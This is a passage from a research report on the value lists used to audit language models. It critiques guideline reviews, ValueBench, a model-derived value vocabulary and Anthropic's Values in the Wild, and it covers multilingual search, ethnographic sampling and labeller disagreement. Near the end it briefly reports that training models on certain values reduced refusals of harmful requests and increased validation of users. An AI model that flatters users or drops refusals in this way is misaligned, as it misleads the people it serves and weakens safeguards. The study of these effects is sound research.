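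Some tools for assessing AI systems use official principles. *Ethics Without Teeth* describes a semi-automated program by Cappelli and Di Marzo Serugendo that checks AI systems against 13 principles from European and international regulatory frameworks. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* describes the design of a scorecard for Australian workplaces and refers to the eight principles in Australia's national framework. The discussion paper for that framework is one of the 84 documents in the 2019 review.

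Both tools take their principles from the rules or guidelines themselves, not from a count of how often each principle appears. They assess whether a system or its use meets a standard, rather than describing the values a model expresses. The clearest influence is from one review to the next, through shared documents and starting lists.

### What institutions commit to

Neither the 11 principles nor the 17 include a category for family, religion or tradition. It may be unfair to call this a gap, because guidelines record what institutions commit to rather than sampling what people value. The journal version of the 2019 review, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, describes its subject as non-legal norms issued by organizations. A telephone company, for example, has good reason to promise its customers privacy but little reason to make commitments about respect for parents.

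This is a good defence of the lists but not of the claim of global agreement, because the reviews also miss many institutional commitments. Corrêa and colleagues cite research showing that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have data protection and privacy laws, and that Mauritius has an AI strategy. Yet they found only one African document. They suggest that African institutions discuss these questions in forms the review's search wasn't designed to find.

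"Commit" is also too strong a word for many of the documents. Only 24 of the 84 in the 2019 review address people within the publisher's sphere, such as its members or employees. In the later review, 56% of the documents merely recommend what others should do.

Some institutions do include religion and tradition. According to the appendix of *Ethics Without Teeth*, Kenya's AI strategy includes cultural preservation, and the Malta Declaration of 2025 includes the sanctity of human life. Indonesia's strategy adopts the five principles of Pancasila, the country's state philosophy, the first of which is belief in one God. A reviewer using either list would have to leave that belief out or classify it under another value, such as dignity or freedom.

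## Lists made for language models: ValueBench, model vocabularies and real conversations

Each list discussed so far came from one group, such as philosophers, psychologists, Chinese scholars or the institutions that publish guidelines. AI researchers have tried three ways to avoid this dependence. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) pooled dozens of published questionnaires. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took its vocabulary from texts that language models had written. *Values in the Wild*, by Saffron Huang and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, collected the values that the company's chatbot, Claude, expressed in real conversations.

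| | ValueBench | Generative psycho-lexical approach | Values in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | 44 published inventories | Texts written by language models | 308,210 conversations with Claude |
| Source of the names | The inventories' authors | Mostly a language model called Kaleido | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Number of names | 453 | 123 | 3,307 |
| Broadest grouping | The inventories' own scales | 5 factors | 5 categories |

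### Pooling published questionnaires

The model of the path from a value to a category suggests why pooling inventories (published questionnaires or lists) might help. If a value has a 10% chance of appearing on any one list, it has a 99% chance of appearing on at least one of 44 independent lists (1 - 0.9^44). But if the lists borrow so much from each other that they amount to only ten independent ones, the chance falls to 65%.

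The inventories in ValueBench overlap. Its catalogue has 46 rows, two more than the stated total, and together they list 586 values. If 453 is the number left after Ren and colleagues removed repeats, more than a fifth of the entries were repeats. The catalogue includes two of Schwartz's questionnaires, two versions of moral foundations theory, and two questionnaires that measure the same five aspects of people's dislike of uncertainty. It also includes Hofstede's questionnaire and separate scales for two of his dimensions.

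The table shows 12 inventories whose origins are clear from earlier sections or from the works that Ren and colleagues cite. The other 34 would have to be traced one by one.

| Inventory | Values | Origin or test population |
|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's survey | 40 | Written in the United States, partly from interviews in Michigan |
| England's values of managers (1967) | 49 | American managers |
| Schwartz's two questionnaires | 66 and 32 | Written in Israel, tested in dozens of countries |
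| Hofstede's survey | 10 | Based on IBM employees in 40 countries |
| HEXACO personality inventory | 31 | Based on studies of adjectives in seven languages |
| Social Axioms Survey | 7 | International team, tested in 11 countries |
| Analysis-Holism Scale | 10 | Short versions tested in Spain and the United States |
| Moral foundations, 2008 and 2023 | 5 and 6 | American theory, with later tests in 25 populations |
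| Two scales on coping and personal control | 1 each | Published in Chinese journals |

Pooling inventories does widen the range of cultures the catalogue draws on. Researchers tested several of these inventories in many countries, and another scale in the catalogue measures concern for "face". But the two scales from Chinese journals contribute only two of the 586 entries, and neither the Chinese Value Survey nor the African Values Survey is included. The dimension that Bond's team found with the Chinese survey appears only through Hofstede's work.

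The pool also leans towards personality. Ren and colleagues classify 24 of the 46 inventories purely as personality measures, including a rating scale for anxiety disorders and a measure of stress. They acknowledge that a few dimensions have little to do with values. Six of the nine inventories they classify purely as value theory cite works about managers, business research or consumers.

ValueBench also has no questions for those nine, only their value names. They account for 229 of the 586 entries. Of the remaining 357, which an auditor could put to a model, 246 (69%) come from the pure personality inventories. The test is therefore closer to a personality test than the figure of 453 values suggests.

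Ren and colleagues warn that their work may inherit regional and cultural biases from the original materials. Pooling inventories can't remove a bias that most of them share, and a large pool can make that bias harder to notice.

### Turning statements into requests for advice

Earlier audits mostly asked models to rate their agreement with statements about themselves. Ren and colleagues object that real users rarely ask for such ratings and that models often refuse to give them. They changed the procedure as follows:

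1. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, rewrites a statement as a yes-or-no request for advice. "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life" might become "Should I live in a clear and structured way?"
2. The model under test answers in its own words.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rates the answer from 0 (leaning towards "no") to 10 (leaning towards "yes").
4. The researchers average the ratings for each value. If agreement with an item counts against the value, they first subtract the rating from 10.

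Suppose a value has three items with ratings of 8, 6 and 3, and the last item counts against it. Its score is then (8 + 6 + 7) / 3 = 7.

The new procedure can change the result, as in Ren and colleagues' example of a model whose rating of a statement was inconsistent with its advice on the same subject. Advice is probably the better guide to how a chatbot could influence its users. But psychologists validated the original statements by having people rate themselves, and that evidence may not apply to requests for advice. An auditor also cannot compare a score of 7 with the average for Swedes, because the Swedes answered a different question on a different scale.

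Ren and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024. All scored high on Schwartz's security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism and low on power, and all were fairly accepting of uncertainty. They differed more on hedonism, decisiveness and concern for face. People's judgments of which answers should score higher matched GPT-4 Turbo's in 80% of the cases checked, so large differences between scores are more trustworthy than small ones.

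The researchers also showed the six models individual items and asked which values lay behind them. A model's first suggestion was relevant to the inventory's own label in 66% to 70% of cases, and at least one of its first three was in 79% to 85%. But GPT-4 Turbo judged relevance, using a lenient standard that also accepted opposite or broader values. These results matter for the other two methods because they rely on language models to name values.

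### A vocabulary from models' answers

The generative psycho-lexical approach builds on an older idea in psychology that a language will have words for whatever values matter to its speakers. Psychologists using this idea collect value words from a dictionary, ask people to rate them, and look for factors in the ratings, much like the dictionary check suggested earlier for Schwartz's list. Ye and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ValueBench, replaced both the dictionary and the people with language models.

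1. They gathered texts by language models from four existing collections. One consists of 11,928 answers to ValueBench's questions, and another was made for research on AI safety.
2. A language model broke the texts into short statements that reflect values, such as "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects".
3. Kaleido, a model built to name human values, rights and duties, named the values behind each statement. One collection skipped these two steps because it already consisted of value words.
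4. The researchers removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent name each time. This reduced 1,183 names to 123.
5. They put one request for advice per value to 33 language models. Each model answered under 21 different instructions, such as to answer as an assistant that desires being ambitious and successful. The researchers treated the 693 combinations as if they were 693 respondents.
6. Other models scored the answers for all 123 values, and the researchers looked for groups of values whose scores rose and fell together. They used principal component analysis, which, like factor analysis, summarizes many correlated scores with a few dimensions.

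Ye and colleagues found five factors and dropped values that did not fit clearly into one of them. Their published table has 92 of the 123 values.

| Factor | Values | Examples | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.919 |
| Rule-following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 |
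| Self-competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.761 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, logic, neutrality | 0.722 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the values in a factor rise and fall together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. It also depends on the number of values. In its standardized form,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

where k is the number of values and r is their average correlation. By this formula, an alpha of 0.957 with 43 values implies an average correlation of about 0.34, while 0.722 with four values implies about 0.39. Rationality has the lowest alpha because it is short, and its values actually hang together slightly better than those in social responsibility.

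None of the 92 values covers family, loyalty or religion. Tradition appears only as an opposite of risk-taking, and cultural preservation has the weakest loading of the 43 values in social responsibility, at 0.445. This vocabulary, taken from models, therefore has some of the same gaps as Value Imprint's.

### How the five factors compare with Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues argue that their five factors describe language models better than Schwartz's values do. They tested how well each system accounted for the correlations among the models' scores. The five factors scored 0.68 on the comparative fit index, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. All three are far below the usual target of 0.95, and on another measure of fit the five factors did slightly worse than either version of Schwartz's system.

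The comparison also favours the new system. Ye and colleagues chose its values because they fitted the five factors, whereas a program sorted the same vocabulary into Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. They held back half of the data to test their own system, but both halves came from the same 33 models and 21 instructions.

In a more practical test, they used the scores to predict which of two models was safer. Predictions from the five factors were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups and 74% for his ten values. The reported uncertainties were ±9, ±15 and ±16 points, so the lead over the four groups could easily be due to chance.

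Schwartz's theory also influenced the new factors. Of the 21 instructions, 19 matched the 19 values of his refined theory, one was neutral, and one concerned animal welfare. Principal component analysis can find only dimensions on which respondents differ, and these instructions created many of the differences. If Ye and colleagues had told models to answer as devoted children or loyal friends, other values might have varied enough to form a factor.

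Unsurprisingly, then, four of the five factors are closely related to values in Schwartz's system. Risk-taking correlates at -0.78 with security, self-competence at 0.66 with achievement, social responsibility at 0.65 with benevolence, and rule-following at 0.62 with security. The exception is rationality, whose strongest correlation is 0.47, with universalism. The models received no instruction to be rational, so this factor is the best evidence that the method can find something Schwartz's list lacks.

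### What the training text contributes

Language models learn their words from text, most of it written by people. Taking a vocabulary from models therefore replaces one human sampling frame with another, the text that developers happened to collect. This frame is much larger than nine journals, but its omissions are hard to list.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training text matters. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to measure how language models balance competing aims. The starting model and the text it first learned from had more persistent effects than the later feedback data or the training method. But the study did not examine vocabulary. To find out how much a value list depends on training text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical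 models on different texts and repeat all the steps of making the list with each one.

Twelve of the 33 models come from Chinese developers, so the set's training texts were probably more varied than those of an all-American set. However, Ye and colleagues worked only in English. A model trained on many texts about *xiao* may still not mention it when someone asks in English whether to change jobs.

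The models that did the labelling may affect the list as much as the texts do. Kaleido supplied about 122,000 of the 127,000 value labels, but used no more than 395 different names for any one collection. Another team had made the collection of value words by asking models to list their own values, and its roughly 5,000 labels included 745 different names. Many of these must be near-synonyms, but a value missing from Kaleido's labels could enter the list only through that collection.

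Asking models directly to list their values also produces an incomplete list. Ye and colleagues found nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism among the 745 names, although all three appeared in models' answers to requests for advice.

Ye and colleagues checked the coverage of the 123 values by looking for them in 512 real conversations between people and chatbots. Every conversation matched at least six, while Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of conversations. But a list of 123 names has many more chances to match than a list of ten. The average conversation matched 47.6 names, more than a third of the list, which suggests that the detector counted matches very loosely. This test also can't reveal values missing from both lists.

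### Collecting values from conversations

*Values in the Wild* uses a random sample of 700,000 conversations that users of the free and Pro versions of Claude held on Anthropic's website for the chatbot between 18 and 25 February 2025. Huang and colleagues wanted conversations in which values could influence the reply, so they had a Claude model remove those that mainly called for facts. For example, the model would remove a question about the capital of France but could keep one about how to design a piece of software. This left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

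Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and described the values in Claude's replies in one to four words each. It had no list to choose from and could name several values or none. Its instructions were to include values that a reply only implied. For users, it recorded only values they had stated explicitly, partly to protect their privacy. This produced 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users.

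The researchers used a program to represent the name of each of Claude's 3,307 values as a set of numbers, so that names with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm grouped neighbouring names, and a Claude model proposed broader categories and assigned the names to them. Repeating this produced 266 groups, then 26, then five. The researchers chose the number five in advance. They also reviewed every group and rewrote unclear names by hand.

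| Category | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and good use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Sound reasoning and the pursuit of knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and well-being |

Filial piety finally appears under its own name, among the rare values that make up most of the list. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04% of the time, or in fewer than about 125 conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample. Readers can't see filial piety in a table with five categories, just as they couldn't if it were counted under "duty". But Anthropic has published the individual values with their frequencies, so an auditor can look it up.

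Six people checked the method on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the values named for Claude to be accurate in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%). This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the reviewers did not require an exact match. The instructions asked them to think of the values they would have named themselves, and to accept the model's answer if it covered those values well and rested on sensible reasoning. The researchers also did not measure how far the reviewers agreed.

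The reviewers also found some cases hard to judge in principle. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, religious devotion guides the text, but it is debatable whether that value is Claude's or only the user's. *Values in the Wild* counts such values as Claude's, so a high count for a value can mean users often asked for texts that express it.

### Values that older lists lack

Huang and colleagues compared their results with established lists of human values. All of Schwartz's and Rokeach's values seemed to have an equivalent among Claude's, but not the reverse, because few of the human lists included epistemic or analytical values such as "logical coherence" and "strategic thinking".

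This is direct evidence that the domain a value list was written for skews what it includes. Psychologists wrote their lists to describe what guides people's lives, and people seldom name logical coherence as a life goal. A chatbot helps with reports, arguments and computer programs, where coherence matters constantly. An auditor who used only Schwartz's ten values would have no obvious category for coherence.

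Other methods point to the same gap. Kiesel and colleagues had to add a category for logic and objectivity when they labelled arguments, and in the generative approach, rationality was the factor least like Schwartz's values. Not every list has this gap. Rokeach's includes "logical", and Value Imprint has two categories for seeking information and knowledge.

The prominence of practical values is less certain because it depends on counting values that replies only imply. For example, a user asked for a shorter name for an artificial cake on a shopping website, and the extracting model inferred helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence from the reply. When Huang and colleagues asked only for values that the assistant had stated, the same conversation yielded none. Across the study, ethical and epistemic values dominated the stated ones. Epistemic values are therefore prominent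 under both definitions, but much of the lead of practical values comes from counting routine good service.

### Whose conversations, and who read them

Even without a fixed list, the values found depend on which conversations are sampled. The resulting list could include only values that Claude expressed to users of one company's website during one week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of the conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers also discarded anything that occurred in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values could not be included.

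"Helpfulness" was the most common value, appearing in 23.4% of conversations, but the model that identified the values belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the replies. Huang and colleagues note that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasized it, though it may also be better than an outsider at recognizing the principles behind its own replies. Having a model from another company reread a sample of the conversations could show how much the result depends on which model identifies the values.

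The value names are short English phrases even when the conversation was in another language, and Huang and colleagues say this could underrepresent other cultures. If Claude encouraged a user to show *xiao*, the extracting model could write "filial piety", "family duty" or "respect". Only "filial piety" would preserve most of the meaning.

The results vary even among Claude models. Huang and colleagues analysed a separate sample of 9,218 conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Helpfulness appeared in 10.5% of them, compared with 24.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while academic rigour and emotional authenticity moved into the ten most common values. This is partly because people used Opus differently, above all to write academic papers. But when the researchers compared similar creative writing tasks, Opus still strongly supported users' values more often than the other models did.

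Differences between companies' models are another reason not to treat Claude's values as those of AI in general. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each required a choice between values. Model families differed systematically in which values they prioritized, even when their developers had similar training goals.

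### Choosing 15 values for training

The extraction method has already spread beyond Anthropic. Arora and colleagues, whose count of values in preference data appears earlier in this report, used the same instructions with a model from the French company Mistral. They then trained models to express each of 15 chosen values, to see what else would change.

To be eligible, a value had to appear in only one of the two replies in at least 500 pairs. It also had to belong to the social, protective or personal category of *Values in the Wild*. This second rule suits a study of character traits such as empathy and humour, but it excluded the practical and epistemic categories. It therefore removed the values that older lists most clearly lacked, such as logical coherence, which *Values in the Wild* had included.

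Arora and colleagues checked the labels more strictly than Huang and colleagues had. For each of the 15 values, they took 100 replies that the Mistral model had labelled with it. Three people read each reply and could tick any or none of four values, one of which was the model's label. A label counted as correct if at least one of the three ticked it.

By this standard, 76.67% of the labels were correct on average. The rate ranged from 99% for violence down to 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. In 62 of the 100 replies labelled as expressing empathy, none of the three readers identified it. A second figure, 77.24%, is based only on values that all three readers agreed on, so it omits the 46% of replies for which they had no value in common.

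The average gives each value equal weight, although empathy has about 100 times as many pairs as violence. Weighting each value by its number of pairs lowers the figure to about 64%. This estimate is rough because it assumes the labels in the checked replies were as accurate as those in the rest.

Arora and colleagues suggest that people overlook empathy because they expect it of every chatbot. Huang and colleagues' reviewers similarly struggled to tell ordinary helpfulness from helpfulness that went beyond it. If Arora and colleagues are right, the model that extracts values may be correct and the human readers too demanding.

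The results for honesty complicate the explanation, because developers want every chatbot to be honest too, yet readers confirmed 84% of the honesty labels. The instructions may have helped, since they gave honesty as an example and told readers to recognize it by a mention of what the assistant can or cannot do. Similar guidance might have helped readers recognize empathy. Researchers could test this by giving new readers a definition of empathy. They could also include replies from people alongside those from chatbots, since readers would have less reason to take a person's warmth for granted.

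Errors in the labels also affect the study's later steps. Arora and colleagues trained models on the labelled replies, then used the same extraction method to measure whether the training had worked. With one common training setting, the method labelled about 71% of the texts from models trained and instructed to be empathetic as showing empathy. If it applies that label to texts that readers wouldn't find empathetic, the true figure could be much lower.

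The choice of 15 values also determined which side effects the researchers could discover. Training for creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests more than training for deception or violence did. Training for any of the 15 made models more likely to validate what users said. It is unknown whether training for logical coherence or thoroughness would do the same, because the selection rule left those values out.

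## How a value audit could be made less biased

Auditors can reduce bias at every stage, from finding the sources of a value list to reporting the results. Each remedy addresses only the omissions made at its own stage, so a better questionnaire will not restore a value that the literature search missed.

### Searching in more languages

A reviewer who searches only English-language journals misses all work published in other languages. The number of values missed this way is unknown, but conservation biologists have measured the loss of evidence in their own field. For *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) screened 419,679 papers from 326 journals in 16 languages other than English and found 1,234 that tested ways to protect wildlife. An existing database held 4,412 English studies that met the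 same criteria, so more than a fifth of the evidence was in other languages. Adding the non-English studies increased the area with any evidence by 25% and the number of bird species covered by 32%.

Screening whole journals also avoids relying on a search phrase. A reviewer who goes through every issue will find an essay on *xiao* even if it doesn't contain the words "human value". But this method is slow, and the biologists had to screen about 340 papers for each one they kept.

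In 10 of the 16 languages, the non-English studies tended to have weaker designs than the English ones. This is a serious drawback when judging whether a conservation measure works, but it matters less for a value list, because even a modest essay can show that people hold a value.

Leaving out studies in other languages often makes little difference in medical reviews. Bedenlier, Buntins and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence syntheses in educational technology research*, cite three medical studies that found no systematic bias from it. *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews* describes the evidence as conflicting, except in complementary and alternative medicine, where the exclusion consistently affected the findings. Medical reviewers usually want an average effect, which changes little if the missing studies resemble the rest. But someone compiling a value list wants every distinct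 value, so leaving out even one paper can matter if it contains a value the others lack.

Searching local journals might also reduce publication bias in the strict sense. Bedenlier and colleagues describe a concern in medicine that researchers whose first language isn't English publish null results in local journals. If psychologists do the same, a report that a value questionnaire failed in Indonesia may exist in an Indonesian-language journal.

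### Databases, references and phrases

Using a bigger database would only partly reduce the bias. Web of Science and Scopus, two widely used citation indexes, cover European journals much better than those from sub-Saharan Africa. OpenAlex, a free alternative, also has gaps. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that its coverage by country was inconsistent with Web of Science's, particularly for China, Indonesia and Russia. OpenAlex also often mislabels texts in other languages as English, as Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière note in *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (2025), so a reviewer who filters it for Indonesian-language papers will miss some that it contains. Regional indexes such as SciELO and Redalyc in Latin America, or KoreaScience in South Korea, can fill some of the gaps.

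Reviewers often extend a search by following the references in papers already found, but this leads them back to English-language work. Pradier and colleagues found that English accounted for 85.5% of the publications in one large index in 2023, but for 98.9% of the references in publications from 1990 to 2023. Mislabelled texts probably make the figure for references somewhat too high.

Reviewers need to test search phrases as well as translate them, since *bu daode* and "immoral" bring to mind different acts. They can try a phrase on works they already know to be relevant. If it finds only 16 of 100 known essays on filial piety, it will probably miss most of the unknown ones too, and the reviewers should try other phrases.

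Many systematic reviews exclude studies that aren't in English. Of 305 reviews in psychology that Bedenlier and colleagues cite, at least 133 considered only studies in English, and just 14 set no language limits. In their own study of 446 reviews of educational technology, they found search phrases in only five languages. Reviews by multilingual teams were no more likely to be multilingual.

Researchers may deliberately search for non-English studies and still include none. According to *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies*, researchers explicitly searched for such studies in 39% of 300 reviews from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, but only 15% of the 300 reviews included any. It's unclear from these figures whether relevant studies didn't exist, the search missed them or the reviewers rejected them.

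Reviewers could show where works in each language were excluded by publishing a count, broken down by language, of the works left after each stage of the review. For Value Imprint, a zero for Chinese at the search stage would have made it obvious that the choice of journals had excluded Chinese work.

### What weighting can and can't correct

Reviewers who count works to see which values are prominent could try to correct the counts afterwards. If they know each work's chance of inclusion, they can weight the work by the inverse of that chance, as survey statisticians do with households. The table uses the chances for values A and B from the model of the path, and adds a value C whose literature is entirely in an excluded language.

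| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of inclusion | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Expected number included | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight (1 / chance) | 20 | 500 | undefined |
| Weighted estimate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Without weights, A seems to make up 96% of the literature. Weighting gives A and B half each, which corrects the imbalance between them but still overstates both, because the true share of each is a third. Weighting can't correct the omission of C, because C has no work to weight.

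Even for B, the correction is unreliable, because the estimate will be 500 if the search finds one work and 2,000 if it finds four. The search also has a 13.5% chance of finding none, in which case it misses B entirely, just as it misses C. C can be corrected only by using a different source.

### Sampling societies instead of papers

Auditors could instead sample societies and look up what people in each one consider good. This method can include societies whose own scholars have published nothing, as long as someone has written about them.

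For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies (detailed accounts of how a people lives). They studied 60 societies that earlier researchers had drawn at random from six world regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

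The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms using the archive's subject headings and a keyword search. The archive's description of its "Ethics" heading gives filial piety as an example, so this method could find a value that a search for "human value" might miss.

They then checked each paragraph for the seven kinds of behaviour in Morality-as-Cooperation, the theory that Zewail and colleagues used for their second test. Two researchers coded everything, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Of the 962 observations of whether people approved of a behaviour, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, some of whom admired open theft as a show of dominance.

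This is good evidence that the seven values are widespread, but weak evidence on whether there are others. Curry and colleagues derived the seven from game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation, before they read the paragraphs. Only 761 of the 3,460 paragraphs (22%) contained a judgment about any of the seven. Some of the rest may contain no moral judgment, but if any expressed an eighth value, the study had no category for it.

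The archive also depends on its ethnographers. Their works appeared between 1704 and 2009, with an average publication year of 1961, so the values they describe may no longer be current. Ethnographers can disagree about the same people. One wrote that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid, while another wrote that they consider help free and see no moral duty to return it. A coder who read only one of them could reach the wrong conclusion about reciprocity.

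### From 60 societies to 256

The two quotations about the Navajo come from a larger study. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) replaced the human coders with a dictionary of English words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "mediator" for fairness. They and five colleagues who knew the theory proposed the first words, then added related ones from a lexical database and removed those that didn't fit.

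This let them cover 256 societies. Another 75 in the archive had no paragraphs under "Ethics", so they were left out. The table shows the share of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, by dictionary | 196 others, by dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
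| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The dictionary method found values in far too many paragraphs. Human coders found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The dictionary method flagged 579, only 110 of which the coders had also identified. Its agreement with the coders, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

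The method wrongly found family values in about 20% of the paragraphs that lacked them. Such errors accumulate when researchers ask whether a value appears anywhere in a society's record. If the errors are independent, a society whose record has ten paragraphs, none of which mention family values, still has about a 90% chance of appearing to have them.

Alfano and colleagues argue that the overestimate is about the same in both groups of societies, so the values are probably about as common in the 196 as in the 60. That is plausible for the group as a whole, but the method can't show that a particular society holds a particular value.

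A study could also take its categories from the texts. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* looks for categories in traditional societies' lists of behaviour that brings divine punishment. This avoids deciding on seven values in advance, but a list of taboos probably reveals more about what people forbid than about what they admire.

### Asking the public

Auditors could also ask people directly. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, point to a project now known as PRISM, which recorded detailed feedback and preferences from participants in 75 countries. This is much broader than most alignment research. Only 29 of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read stated how many people had rated the model's replies. Those papers usually had fewer than 100 raters, although one had 13,000. The figure of 29 is rough, because pairs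 of annotators agreed only 64% of the time on the question about rater numbers.

A large number of countries can make a project look more representative than it is. If 1,500 people were divided evenly among 75 countries, each country's sample would be 20 people, too few to show how views differ within it. An online project also excludes everyone without internet access, however many countries it includes.

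Feedback on replies doesn't produce a value list by itself, because someone still has to decide which value lies behind each preference. To build a list, it would be more useful for auditors to ask people an open question about what a good answer should respect, before showing them any categories. Bond asked Chinese scholars for values in much the same way, but auditors could ask a broader group. People would still leave out values they take for granted.

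### Leaving room for values that aren't on the list

A "none of these" option helps only if auditors report how often labellers choose it and then read the texts they chose it for. If labellers had chosen it for 5% of the texts in Value Imprint, that category would have been larger than Justice. Auditors should also use more than one labeller, since GPT-4o and Gemini differed widely on how many morals fell outside Schwartz's list.

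Disagreement between labellers can also reveal a gap. Curry and colleagues' coders agreed well on property (a chance-corrected score of 0.75) but hardly at all on fairness (0.14). The third coder counted sharing in general as fairness, while the other two counted only the division of a disputed resource, so the third found fairness in 148 paragraphs where the others did not.

The coders discussed their differences until they agreed completely, and dropped general sharing. Yet Curry and colleagues report that the ethnographies contained ample praise for sharing and generosity, and condemnation of stinginess. People in many of these societies evidently valued sharing and generosity, but the list had no clear place for them. The later dictionary put both generosity and bravery under heroism, so a high count for heroism could come from either.

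Better training would have raised agreement on fairness but would not have added a category for generosity. An auditor could instead collect the disputed and unlabelled texts and ask people from several cultures to sort them into categories and name each one. People from each culture should work separately at first, so that a larger or more confident group doesn't choose the names for everyone. Letting a model name the values, as in *Values in the Wild*, is cheaper, but the names will reflect that model's tendencies and language.

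Longer lists are often harder to apply consistently, but clear definitions matter as well as length. Curry and colleagues used only seven categories and still had an agreement score of 0.14 on one of them. Auditors can also have labellers record both a specific value and a broader category. If one labeller chooses filial piety and another chooses respect for elders, they disagree on the specific value but may still agree on the category. The auditor can then report agreement at both levels and still list filial piety by name.

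Some disagreement between labellers isn't error. Using agreement scores assumes that labellers are interchangeable, which Smart and colleagues reject for their own annotators. Arzberger and colleagues give the example of a statement that blames immigrants for all of a country's problems, which one group may regard as hate speech and another as a political opinion. If auditors take a majority vote, they record only the larger group's reading. They could keep both by reporting each group's labels separately.

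### Matching the test to the comparison

For questionnaires, the most useful rule is to require only as much measurement invariance as the conclusion needs. An auditor who claims that a model is closer to Swedes than to Nigerians on tradition is comparing averages, so needs equal intercepts or a good substitute.

One substitute is partial invariance, in which researchers let the intercepts of a few items differ between countries and use the rest for the comparison. Suppose three items measure universalism and people in countries X and Y are equally universalist, but the translation used in Y raises answers to the third item by 0.6 points. Y's average score is then 0.2 points higher, but a model that lets the third item's intercept differ between the countries estimates no difference in universalism.

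The method depends on the researcher trusting the right items. If the translation had instead raised the first two items by 0.6, a researcher who trusted the majority would treat the third item as faulty. The model would then put Y ahead by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 units on the factor, although the two countries are equal. It would fit the averages perfectly, so the researcher could not detect the error from the fit.

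Approximate methods, such as the Bayesian test of universalism and the alignment test of the newer moral questionnaire, have a similar weakness because they assume most items are nearly comparable.

Researchers need a reference outside the questionnaire to detect a shift that affects every item. They could describe the same fictional person to respondents in two countries and ask how much that person cares about equality. If respondents in one country give higher ratings, they probably use the scale differently, and researchers can adjust for it. This assumes that people in both countries understand the description in the same way.

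None of these methods can add a missing value. That requires item writers from more places, as the history of the Social Axioms Survey suggests, and they need to contribute before the first test removes any items.

### Repeating the audit with another list

An auditor can check whether a conclusion depends on the value list by analyzing the same outputs again with a second list, though this can never prove that either list is complete. The second list should have different gaps from the first. Moral foundations theory pairs well with Curry and colleagues' Morality-as-Cooperation, which has categories for family, reciprocity, bravery and property that moral foundations theory lacks, but has none for care or purity.

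*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) shows how much a change of list can matter. In the study, five older language models answered questions from the World Values Survey. Three models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or any of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judged it to be one.

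| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

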